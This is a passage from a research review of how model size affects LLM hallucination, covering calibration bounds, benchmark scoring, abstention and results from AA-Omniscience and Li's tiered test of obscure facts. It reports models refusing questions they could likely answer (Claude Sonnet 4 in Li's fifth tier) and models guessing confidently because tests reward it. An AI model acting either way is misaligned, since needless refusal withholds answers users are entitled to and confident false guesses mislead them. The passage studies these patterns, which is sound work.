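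These percentages probably overstate how often a model had the answer available. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model began with an acceptable first token and then went wrong, for example by answering "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model had stored anything about Smith. Yeom and colleagues also marked an answer wrong unless it contained an accepted form exactly. In their largest models, most of the answers that began acceptably matched an accepted form for two tokens, so some may have been correct answers missing from the list of accepted forms. Commitment failures with a wrong first token are better evidence that the model had the answer available, but they make up only about 3% of errors in the smallest models and 6% to 10% in the largest.

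In those cases, the probability of the wrong token rose with model size, from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 at all sizes in models without post-training. Training a large model to follow instructions therefore seems to make it more confident when it picks the wrong answer over a correct one it has partly stored.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, several of the same researchers (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) later gave models the first token of the correct answer. They tested 16 models with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters, using only answers at least two tokens long. The hint corrected 40% to 50% of errors in 13 of the models and a smaller share in the three weakest, which all had 1 billion parameters or fewer. Above that size, larger models made fewer errors, but the hint corrected nearly the same share of them.

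A first token also makes guessing easier. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might think of Paris when told it starts with "P". To control for this, Sok and colleagues gave four models both the right first token and a wrong one of the same type, such as "L" for London, to which the model had given about the same probability. They used only questions for which the right start was not among the model's leading candidates. The models continued the right start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. If a model either recognizes the right start or picks at random, these figures mean that it recognizes the start in only 20% to 33% of cases. The experiment is good evidence of some hidden knowledge, but many of the answers corrected by the hint could still be guesses.

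In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) examined what happens inside a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model during these failures. They collected facts that the model got right with one prompt and wrong with another, then read off the most likely answer at each layer. The right answer typically ranked first at some layer in 78% of successful attempts but only 31% of failed ones. In most failures, then, the model never retrieved the fact, but in some it did, and a later layer suppressed it.

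These results are compatible with the finding that rewording made no difference in WikiProfile. Calderon and colleagues compared overall success rates for two sets of wordings, and those rates can be equal even if a model gets different facts right with each set.

### Training a small model to recall more

If small models hold facts that they can't recall, the right training should improve their answers without teaching them new facts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this with reinforcement learning. A model repeatedly answered factual questions without reasoning first, and training made it more likely to give the answers that another model judged correct. The researchers removed any test question about a fact covered by the training questions.

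On Natural Questions, the training raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 21% to 34%, about what the 72-billion-parameter version scored before the same training. It also raised the larger model's score from 35% to 50%, so the gap between them remained. Among questions that models originally got wrong, the training fixed about 84% of those they had answered correctly in at least 65 of 128 repeated attempts beforehand, about half of those they had answered correctly in 9 to 16 attempts, and only 6% to 13% of those they had never answered correctly.

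The gains were less impressive on obscure subjects. On PopQA, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 17.0% to 22.3%, but ordinary fine-tuning on other questions and answers helped almost as much, raising its score to 22.1%. Since those examples didn't contain the tested facts, the model may have mostly learned what kinds of answer to expect. On SimpleQA, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 4% to 5% before training and about the same afterwards. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of correct answers for the training to reward. That could happen whether the facts are missing or very hard to retrieve, but the result is no evidence that the models store many rare facts that better retrieval could recover.

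Other training can make recall worse. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that a model's TriviaQA score fell from 65% to 44% after fine-tuning for a specialist field, while its scores on two multiple-choice exams held steady or rose slightly. The model may have become worse at producing facts it could still recognize. However, the exams cover different facts, and TriviaQA scoring requires an exact match, so a change in how the model words its answers could account for some of the fall.

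### How much of the deficit is missing storage

Small models miss some facts in WikiProfile because they didn't encode them, and others because they can't recall them directly. Gemma with 4 billion parameters failed to encode 57% of the facts and encoded another 33% that it couldn't recall directly. If it could recall everything it encoded, it would know 43% of the facts, more than the 36% that the 27-billion-parameter model recalled directly. The 1-billion-parameter model would know only 14% even with perfect recall, so most of its failures are on facts it didn't encode.

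These shares depend on a behavioural test that can be wrong. A model might complete a passage by guessing from the surrounding text, or fail to complete it even though it has stored the fact. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5-mini correctly answered the questions about nearly a fifth of the facts that it had seemed not to encode. It may have inferred some of the answers, but the test may also have missed facts that the model had stored.

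Calderon and colleagues' findings may not extend to the most obscure facts, because they deliberately chose facts that models were likely to have encoded. Even the least visited Wikipedia page covers a subject that someone has written about. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of these facts, whereas the best closed models answered at most 28% of the questions in Li's most obscure tier. Li's test can't separate missing facts from failed recall, but even within Wikipedia, small models encoded a much smaller share of rare facts than of popular ones. If a small model can't recall the founding year of a provincial museum, the main reason is therefore probably that it never stored the fact, although nobody has yet tested encoding and recall separately on facts that obscure.

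## Why a missing fact becomes a false answer

The common explanation of hallucination assumes that a small model that never stored a fact, such as the founding year of a provincial museum, will guess rather than decline to answer. This is largely right for a model fresh from pre-training, because it imitates text, and people who write that a museum "was founded in" almost always go on to give a year. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that good imitation leads to false statements even when the training text contains no errors.

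### Calibration and facts seen once

Their proof depends on calibration, meaning that a predictor's probabilities match how often things actually happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. This is a modest requirement, since a forecaster who gave the yearly average every day would also meet it. A language model is calibrated if the statements it would generate with any given probability, say one in a million each, have that same average frequency in ordinary text. Pre-training tends to produce calibration because probabilities that are systematically too high or too low make predictions worse.

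Ordinary text keeps bringing up new facts, so a calibrated model has to give some probability to statements it has never met. It can't tell which of these are true, and nearly all the plausible ones are false. To estimate how often new facts come up, Kalai and Vempala use an old statistical rule: the chance that the next fact will be new roughly equals the share of the sample made up of facts that appear exactly once. With at least 99% probability,

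false-statement rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 F/H − 7/√n

where F is the number of true facts of some kind, H is the number of plausible falsehoods of the same kind, and n is the number of training documents. The result assumes that each document states at most one fact and that all unseen statements look equally likely to be true. The false statements concern facts that the text left out. A model with a good memory could retain the once-seen facts themselves, whose share only indicates how much is missing.

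For posts about what people had for lunch, F/H is tiny. If half of 100 million such posts state a fact that appears nowhere else, a perfectly calibrated model makes false statements about lunches at least 49.9% of the time. But for birthdays, each true date has only 364 false alternatives, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the formula gives no useful lower limit.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the final version of the paper that OpenAI released in 2025, proved a bound that does work for birthdays. It also allows for questions and abstentions:

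false-answer rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the once-seen share, w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. Suppose that 20 million of 100 million examples are each the only mention of someone's birthday. Then s is 0.20, the second term is 0.005 and the third is 0.015, so a calibrated model gives false answers at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model would give false answers at most about 20% of the time in this example.

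s is a share of mentions, not of people. If a text gives Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's once each, s is 20%, although two of the three people appear only once. The false-answer rate likewise applies to questions that ask for each person's birthday about as often as the text gives it. A test that drew evenly from rarely mentioned people could produce a much higher rate.

Parameter count appears in neither formula, so the same minimum applies to any two calibrated models that learn from the same text, even if one has 1 billion parameters and the other has 1 trillion.

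### Giving up calibration

The bounds allow a model to make fewer false statements if it is miscalibrated. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this with very simple models that generate each item in a film record (actor, co-star, film, director, genre, year) based only on the item before it. They varied how unevenly the training data repeated its records. As the once-seen share rose from 0% to 80%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to 45%. The bound allows 45%, well below the once-seen share of 80%, because miscalibration also rose.

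Miao and Kearns then counted some of the training records twice, which made the models overconfident about those records. This cut the rate of false records by up to half, although the share of facts seen only once hadn't changed. The link between that share and the rate of false records was weaker when most facts appeared about equally often, but the share then varied only between 70% and 90%, so a link would have been hard to detect. They also put invented statements into the prompt of Google's Gemini and again found more false statements when more of the facts appeared once. That experiment tests how a model continues the text in its prompt, so it is only indirect evidence about facts stored in parameters.

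Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that under similar assumptions, any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training text will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training text alone can't remove the problem, but abstaining can, because "I don't know" makes no new factual claim.

### Where model size enters

Size matters for facts that did appear in training, often many times. Kalai and colleagues derive a second source of error by treating the model as a judge of whether answers are valid. The judge accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the smallest number of false answers to any question. They test the judge on a mixture of half true answers and half random false ones, and prove that

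false-answer rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − V/E − δ

where V is the largest number of valid answers to any question.

If a text gives the birthdays of a million people a hundred times each, no fact appears only once, so the first bound allows a false-answer rate of zero. But a model might have room for only 400,000 birthdays and spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates for everyone else. Each date then gets a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects the true birthdays of the other 600,000 people. These make up 60% of the true answers and 30% of the whole test. The bound is then 2 × 0.30 − 1/364, or 59.7%, and the model's actual rate is 59.8%. A model with room for 800,000 birthdays would give false answers about 20% of the time.

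More generally, the judge's error rate can't fall below the lowest rate achievable with any setting of the model's parameters. A larger model that can do everything a smaller one can will have the same minimum or a lower one. Kalai and colleagues calculate this minimum only for much simpler systems, such as a model that predicts each word from just the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model can't use the word "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. For real language models, the theory shows how size could affect errors but doesn't predict by how much.

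Errors in scholarly references suggest that this second source of error is important. Most publications appear in several places, such as CVs and library indexes, so the once-seen bound gives little reason to expect models to invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks simply store titles less reliably than a database does. Consistent with this, Smith and colleagues found that Llama with 8 billion parameters mostly recalled works with thousands of citations and invented many of the rest.

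### False answers about facts seen in training

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) measured errors of this second kind directly in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*. They trained models with 3.15 million to 1.61 billion parameters, not counting the embedding table, on facts from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of statements such as which tracks are on an album. Each fact appeared once per pass through the data. They then gave the models a subject and a relation, and counted any completion that didn't match the database as a hallucination.

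For a given set of facts, larger models and longer training produced fewer false answers. But the largest model, trained on 1% of the database for as many as 200 passes, still gave false answers to about 5% of questions about those facts. Always choosing the most likely answer, instead of sampling, reduced this to about 1.5%. Models of the same size trained on ten times as many facts gave false answers more often, as expected if capacity limits recall.

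Reducing the hallucination rate to 5% on facts seen in training required a model about ten times as large as the usual rule for dividing computing power between model size and data recommends. It also required at least 20 passes over the training data, and that much repetition could make models worse on facts they hadn't seen. No model had a hallucination rate below 50% on those unseen facts. The models had no way to abstain, so the experiment shows how size affects missing knowledge, but not whether a model that lacks a fact has to give a false answer.

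Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to flag false answers, and found that larger models' mistakes were harder to detect. Their measure combined the share of false answers that the detector caught with precision, the share of flagged answers that were really false. This measure depends on how often the model hallucinates, although they describe it as independent of that rate. Suppose a detector catches 90% of false answers and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If half of a model's answers are false, 95% of the flags are correct. If only 5% of the answers are false, 49% of the flags are correct, although the detector is no worse at telling true from false.

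Some of the apparent difficulty therefore comes from larger models making fewer mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that this imbalance strongly affected their results and that they didn't correct for it. The remaining mistakes may also be more plausible, but the experiment can't show how much that matters.

### What fills the gap

When a model lacks a fact, it has usually still learned what kind of answer fits. In the example from OpenAI's paper, DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays, but all three were real dates. The film models put actors and directors in the right places but combined them into films that don't exist. When a model has learned only the format, many values are plausible, so repeated attempts often give different answers.

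In other cases, a more common fact replaces the missing one. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The model responds to "North Korea" and effectively ignores "singer". The interference account predicts similar errors, such as giving a famous bridge's opening year for an obscure bridge. However, a model could make the same mistake simply by giving too little weight to the word that distinguishes the two questions.

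Zhang and colleagues trained models on pairs of invented statements that shared most of their words, with one kind appearing 2 to 100 times as often as the other. The more uneven the ratio, the more often the models gave the common answer to the rare question. The effect was also stronger when the distinguishing words made up less of the sentence.

They also report that larger models overshadow more, and conclude that hallucination rises with the logarithm of model size. An earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), found the same tendency in five fine-tuned models. This seems to contradict Hron and colleagues, but the measure is much narrower than the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues use

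R = (common answer given to the rare question) / (common answer given to the common question)

which leaves out every other kind of wrong answer. With invented figures, R can rise while the total number of false answers falls:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Common question: right answer | 50% | 90% |
| Rare question: right answer | 10% | 40% |
| Rare question: common answer | 20% | 54% |
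| Rare question: other wrong answers | 70% | 6% |
| R | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The comparison across sizes also mixes model families. The Pythia models go up to 2.8 billion parameters, and the larger models have other designs. The five models in the earlier paper all come from different families. The results are reasonable evidence that larger models more often give a common neighbour's answer when they make a mistake, but not that they hallucinate more overall.

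### The incentive to guess

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but most tests reward it for guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. If a wrong answer costs L points, a model with a probability p of being right can expect

p − L(1 − p)

points from answering, and 0 from abstaining. Answering is better only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, equal to the reward, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Penalties of 3 and 9 raise the threshold to 75% and 90%.

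This incentive leads to more false answers in a small model. Suppose one model knows the answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and a larger one knows 600, and each has a 10% chance of guessing correctly when it doesn't know the answer.

| Model | When it doesn't know | Right | False | Score without penalty | Score with penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Guesses | 190 | 810 | 190 | −620 |
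| Smaller | Abstains | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Larger | Guesses | 640 | 360 | 640 | 280 |
| Larger | Abstains | 600 | 0 | 600 | 600 |

The smaller model gives more than twice as many false answers if both models guess whenever they don't know the answer, but neither gives any if both always abstain in those cases. Missing knowledge limits how many questions a model can answer correctly, and how often it guesses at the rest determines how many it answers falsely.

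Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth gave partial credit. They argue that developers therefore end up selecting models that guess. This is plausible, but the count doesn't show how much test scores influenced any particular model.

Their experiment with GPT-5-mini is more direct evidence that guessing is a matter of policy. Without being told how errors would count, the model gave false answers to 21% of short factual questions and abstained on 63%. When the researchers told it to make its best guess, false answers rose to 77% and abstentions fell to 1.5%, while accuracy rose only from 16% to 22%. The parameters were the same in both cases. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, so the model had mostly been right to abstain.

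Changing the scoring isn't enough if a model misjudges its chances of being right. Kalai and colleagues also told four large models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, exactly how abstentions and wrong answers would count. Under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

### Whether small models can judge what they know

OpenAI argues that a small model may more easily identify questions it can't answer, such as questions in Māori if it has learned none of the language. It also correctly notes that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy, but calibration alone isn't enough for useful abstention. A model that is right 10% of the time could assign 10% confidence to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but those scores wouldn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

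The Māori example also covers only complete ignorance. With rare facts, a model has often seen a name without retaining the fact the user wants. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which the mechanism for recognizing a known entity seemed to be separate from the one for retrieving facts about it. A familiar name might therefore lead a model to answer even when the fact is missing. This could happen in a model of any size, and it isn't clear that small models would have the advantage.

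Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) tested this more directly in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*. They had five models answer questions and then judge whether their own answers were correct, and they used the probability a model gave to "correct" as its confidence. The ranking score below is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The table compares GPT-4.1 with the smallest model, the 3-billion-parameter Ministral.

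| Questions | Accuracy, Ministral | Accuracy, GPT-4.1 | Ranking score, Ministral | Ranking score, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 36% | 65% | 57% | 71% |
| Academic subjects | 35% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Medical exams | 20% | 42% | 65% | 64% |

Ministral was much less accurate than GPT-4.1 on all three sets, but it judged its own answers about as well on two of them. Other measures of confidence gave similarly mixed results. This is good evidence that self-judgement doesn't decline as sharply as knowledge does as models get smaller, but it gives little support to the idea that small models are better at judging their own answers. None of the sets consists mainly of obscure facts, and all the scores are fairly low.

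*Second Guess* (2026) argues instead that calibration generally improves with size and that small models are more overconfident. It cites Kalai and Vempala in support, although their bound doesn't involve size. Both views can be true, because the ranking score ignores the level of confidence. A model that gave its right answers 99% confidence and its wrong ones 95% would be badly overconfident, but it would still rank every right answer above every wrong one. A developer could then avoid the wrong answers by making the model abstain below 97%.

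Training can also improve abstention. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters sometimes did better on abstention tests than 70-billion-parameter models without that training. The models differed in both size and training, so the comparison shows only that size alone doesn't determine how well a model abstains.

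Even if a small model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as a large model's does, the small model has more wrong answers to filter out. Suppose each model answers the medical questions only when its confidence is above a threshold that keeps half of its right answers. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, about 70% of the answers Ministral gives would be false, compared with about 46% for GPT-4.1. To match GPT-4.1's share of false answers, Ministral would have to abstain much more often.

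## How hallucination rates are measured across model sizes

If Ministral abstained more often, it would give fewer false answers but also fewer correct ones. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on the measure. A small model can rank first on one common measure and near the bottom on another for the same answers.

### Four ways to score the same answers

Suppose a test has n questions. A model answers c of them correctly and i falsely, gives p answers that are partly right, and abstains on the rest. Then

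accuracy = c / n

overall error rate = i / n

conditional hallucination rate = i / (n − c)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / n

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the index for a test run by the company Artificial Analysis. It ranges from −100 to 100, and a score of 0 means that a model gave as many false answers as right ones. Their conditional rate divides false answers by the total of false answers, partly right answers and abstentions. Many tests have no partly right category, so the denominator includes only false answers and abstentions.

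The first three measures are linked:

overall error rate = (1 − accuracy) × conditional rate

When the test came out in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model by Anthropic's standards, had an accuracy of 16% and a conditional rate of 26%. It gave false answers to 0.84 × 0.26, or about 22%, of all questions. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had an accuracy of 39% and a conditional rate of 81%, so it gave false answers to about 49%. The table adds two other models, with unpublished values calculated from the formulas.

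| Model | Accuracy | Overall error rate | Conditional rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |

Of the four models, Haiku has the lowest rate on both error measures but also the lowest accuracy. GPT-5 ties for the highest accuracy but ranks last on every other measure.

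None of these measures shows how often a model is wrong when it does answer. Excluding partly right answers, about 58% of Haiku's answers and 56% of GPT-5's were false. Haiku's answers were no more reliable than GPT-5's, and it gave far fewer false ones because it answered far fewer questions.

The ranking of models on the index also depends on the penalty for false answers. Each false answer cancels out one right answer, but Jackson and colleagues mention halving the penalty as a possible change. Haiku would then score about 5 and GPT-5 about 14, which would reverse their order.

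With the full penalty, a model scores above zero only if its conditional rate is below A/(1 − A), where A is its accuracy. At an accuracy of 39%, it can guess rather than abstain on up to 64% of the questions it doesn't get right. At 8%, the limit is about 9%. A small model therefore has to abstain almost every time it lacks a fact, whereas a large one can guess fairly often and still score above zero.

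### What AA-Omniscience tests

The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote them from published sources. One question is about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partly right and 28.0 as false. The researchers wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tried them on leading models to make sure the set was hard enough.

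Models get no search tools or documents. The prompt tells them that it is better to admit they don't know than to give a wrong answer, so an instruction to guess doesn't explain GPT-5's 81%. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the answers.

Among open models, accuracy clearly rose with parameter count, but hallucination rates didn't consistently fall, and size didn't predict the index well. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 had a higher index than other models of its size and some larger ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) also noted that Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2, and attributed this to Llama's conditional hallucination rate of 51%, one of the lowest at the time.

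These comparisons mix models from many developers, so they can't isolate the effect of size, but it is easy to find a smaller model in them with a better index than a larger one. A program that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

### Small open models in 2026

Two very small models have since come close to that strategy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in May that MiniCPM5-1B scored −1 on the index, the best in its size class, because it declined most of the questions. Other models with under 2 billion parameters typically attempted a large share and got many wrong. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that MiniCPM5-2B scored −12 and attempted only 29% of the questions.

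The next table compares them with larger models. MiniCPM5-1B's conditional rate and the figures for Claude Fable 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard as of early September 2026. All the overall error rates, MiniCPM5-1B's accuracy and Fable's conditional rate are calculated.

| Model | Accuracy | Overall error rate | Conditional rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | about 1% at most | about 1% | 1% | −1 |
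| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | 22% | −12 |
| Inkling Small | 31% | 39% | 57% | −9 |
| Inkling | 40% | 38% | 63% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |

MiniCPM5-1B, with 1 billion parameters, had the lowest conditional rate on the leaderboard but answered hardly any of the questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, yet judged by the conditional rate alone, MiniCPM5-1B would look about seventy times as trustworthy. Fable guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, but there were few of those, so its overall error rate was not much higher than that of MiniCPM5-2B, which answered about an eighth as many questions correctly.

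The two Inkling models from Thinking Machines are a more useful pair to compare because they belong to one family. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that the smaller model had lower accuracy but also a slightly lower conditional rate. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so both models gave false answers to nearly two-fifths of the questions.

Models in the middle of the size range can do much worse on the index than either MiniCPM5 model. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported scores of −42 for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and −45 for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Both had matched versions of GPT-5 on a combined measure of general ability, but those versions scored −10 on the index. The company attributes the gap to a known link between model size and index scores, and the 397-billion-parameter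 Qwen3.5 did score higher than the 27-billion one, at −30. But all three Qwen and Gemma models would have scored higher by declining every question, so their low scores come from guessing as well as from missing knowledge.

### Wrong answers and refusals about obscure facts

Li's test of obscure facts separates these causes more clearly, because he reports right and wrong answers for each of his seven tiers. In the three hardest tiers, the conditional rates were 89% to 97% for Google's smaller Gemma models, 98% to 99% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and 3% to 4% for the later GPT-5 mini and nano. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but GPT-5 mini and nano guessed far less than GPT-4.1 even though they are presumably much smaller.

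Li's results by tier allow a direct comparison for two open model families of known size. The table pairs models that recalled roughly the same share of facts across the whole test. Its last two columns show averages over the three hardest tiers.

| Model | Correct, all tiers | Correct, hardest tiers | Conditional rate, hardest tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 20% | 1% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 24% | 0% | 4% |
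| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 33% | 7% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 32% | 1% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 40% | 6% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 39% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 47% | 10% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 52% | 10% | 7% |

In both the Gemma and Llama families, knowledge rose steadily with model size, but the conditional rate, meaning how often a model guessed when it couldn't answer, barely changed. That rate differed enormously between the two families at every size. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma model guessed on nearly every obscure question it couldn't answer, while the Llama model of about the same size declined nearly every one.

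Post-training probably accounts for most of this difference, since a model fresh from pre-training rarely declines to answer. This comparison can't prove it, because Gemma and Llama also differ in their training text and design. But the conditional rate can also change between versions of one model at the same size. In these tiers, it was about 28% for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 4% for Llama 3.1 8B.

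The hallucination rate of the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, works out at about 38%, well below the range that Li quotes for small Gemma models. The model gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to about 41% of the questions in the easiest tier, which includes the capital of Norway. Its rate is probably low because it has trouble answering questions at all, not because it is good at declining questions it would get wrong.

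On SimpleQA, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered about the same share of questions correctly, but their conditional hallucination rates, based on OpenAI's figures, were 99% and 33%. Under the Omniscience Index formula, they would score −51 and −4.

In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the smaller models gpt-4o-mini and o1-mini answered fewer questions correctly than gpt-4o and o1-preview. But the two models trained to reason, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined to answer more often than the other two, regardless of size. OpenAI suggests that this may be because reasoning helps a model recognize when it doesn't know an answer.

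Model size still affects the number of false answers when models guess equally often. In Li's three hardest tiers, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini both guessed on almost every question they couldn't answer. GPT-4.1 got 50% of all questions in those tiers right and gave false answers to about 49%, while GPT-4.1-mini got 32% right and gave false answers to about 68%.

### When the answer is in the supplied text

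Parameter count should matter less in tests of faithfulness, such as summarizing a supplied document, than in tests of recall. But a small model may still misread a long or complicated document.

MiniCPM5-2B answered 8% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly but scored 59% on a test that requires models to find and combine information in documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. That test measures correct answers, so it is only indirect evidence about unsupported statements. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with Engram is also consistent with a difference between recalling facts and using supplied text, because switching off the lookup table harmed reading comprehension much less than factual recall.

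Hallucination rates on summarization tests and factual questions can have different denominators. A summarization test may report the share of summaries with at least one unsupported statement, so longer summaries have more chances to fail. A conditional rate on factual questions covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. A small model with a 5% rate on summarization could easily have a 95% conditional rate on factual questions.

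### What can distort a comparison

The choice of questions strongly affects the measured hallucination rate. Li found that models gave wrong answers to between 37% and 47% of questions about founding and opening years, but to under 1% of questions about capitals. He suggests that models can easily produce a plausible four-digit number. Capitals are also better known, so some of the difference comes from what the models know. Whatever the cause, a test made up mostly of questions about dates will show more hallucination than one made up mostly of questions about places.

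A model's conditional rate can also change with the difficulty of the questions. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters had a rate of about 48% in Li's third tier and 3% in his sixth. The model apparently guessed when a subject was somewhat familiar and declined when it was unknown. Anyone who tested it only on very obscure facts would conclude that it hardly ever hallucinates.

Some of this change may come from the questions' wording. Only Li's questions about computer scientists, which are common in the harder tiers, end with an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know the person. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama model's share of false answers was lowest in the sixth tier, which has fewer of these questions than the fifth or seventh.

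Selecting questions by difficulty also makes it hard to see differences in what small models know. Jackson and colleagues used the results of leading models to make AA-Omniscience hard enough to leave room for large models to improve, but this pushes small models towards zero accuracy. The researchers warn that questions written by GPT-5 may favour the GPT-5 family.

Grading is also difficult, and grading decisions change the conditional rate, because partly right answers and abstentions lower it while false answers raise it. Under the instructions for AA-Omniscience's grading model, 100.2 million is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but 28.1 million is only partly right when the reference is 28 million. The instructions also mark "1.5" as incorrect when the answer is version 1.5.0, although they describe it as correct but incomplete. If a model doubts that it knows the answer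 but lists the right name among two possibilities, the grader counts an abstention.

Li estimates from a manual check that his grading model was wrong only 0.1% to 0.2% of the time, but a few of his results are hard to reconcile with that rate. In the most obscure tier, SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters scored 18%, above GPT-5 at 17%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 11% and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 at 3%. The 360-million-parameter model can't plausibly recall more obscure facts than GPT-5, so lucky guesses, lenient grading or credit for vague answers must account for most of its score.

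The denominator of a hallucination rate can be unclear. Li describes his rates in the hardest tiers as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus refusals, and he gives 35% for Gemini 3 Flash and at most 28% for Claude models. Applied to his results by tier, however, that formula gives about 96% for Gemini 3 Flash and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Dividing wrong answers by all answers gives 32% and 30%, much closer to the published figures. His rates for GPT-4.1 and the small GPT-5 models do match the formula. Comparing the Claude and GPT-4.1 figures directly therefore overstates the difference, although a large one remains.

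A model may refuse questions it could answer correctly as well as ones it couldn't. In Li's fifth tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 77% of the questions correctly and 8% incorrectly. The later Claude Sonnet 4 answered 15% correctly and 1% incorrectly, and refused nearly all the rest. If it could have answered as many correctly as its predecessor, its refusals prevented 7 percentage points of incorrect answers but also 62 points of correct ones. That tradeoff would be bad for most users, despite the lower error rate.

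Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether Sonnet 4 still stored those facts, but DeepSeek V4 Pro allows a better test because Li ran it with reasoning both off and on. Turning reasoning on raised its correct answers in the fifth tier from 34% to 84% and its wrong answers from 2% to 12%. The parameters were the same, so many of the refusals with reasoning off must have been about facts the model had stored. But reasoning also helps models recall facts, so reduced caution may explain only part of the change.

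### How to compare sizes fairly

A fair comparison would use several sizes from one model family, with the same post-training and the same prompt. Otherwise, a difference like the one between Gemma and Llama could easily be mistaken for an effect of size. Researchers would also have to check that the developer trained all the models in the same way, since companies often use a large model's output to train smaller ones. They should also report both total and active parameters for any mixture-of-experts models.

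The questions should cover facts of known frequency, from very common to very rare. Model families with public training text, such as Pythia and OLMo, would let researchers count how many documents state each fact. Each frequency band should contain the same mix of dates, names and places. Otherwise, a high hallucination rate in a band full of founding years could be mistaken for an effect of rarity. Each band also needs enough questions for a precise estimate. With 200 questions, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

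Li's results for Gemma 3 and Llama come fairly close to this design. The table gives the overall error rate as a percentage of all questions in each tier. It leaves out the easiest tier, where models above 1 billion parameters give few false answers.

| Model | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 51 | 89 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 94 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 21 | 73 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 82 |
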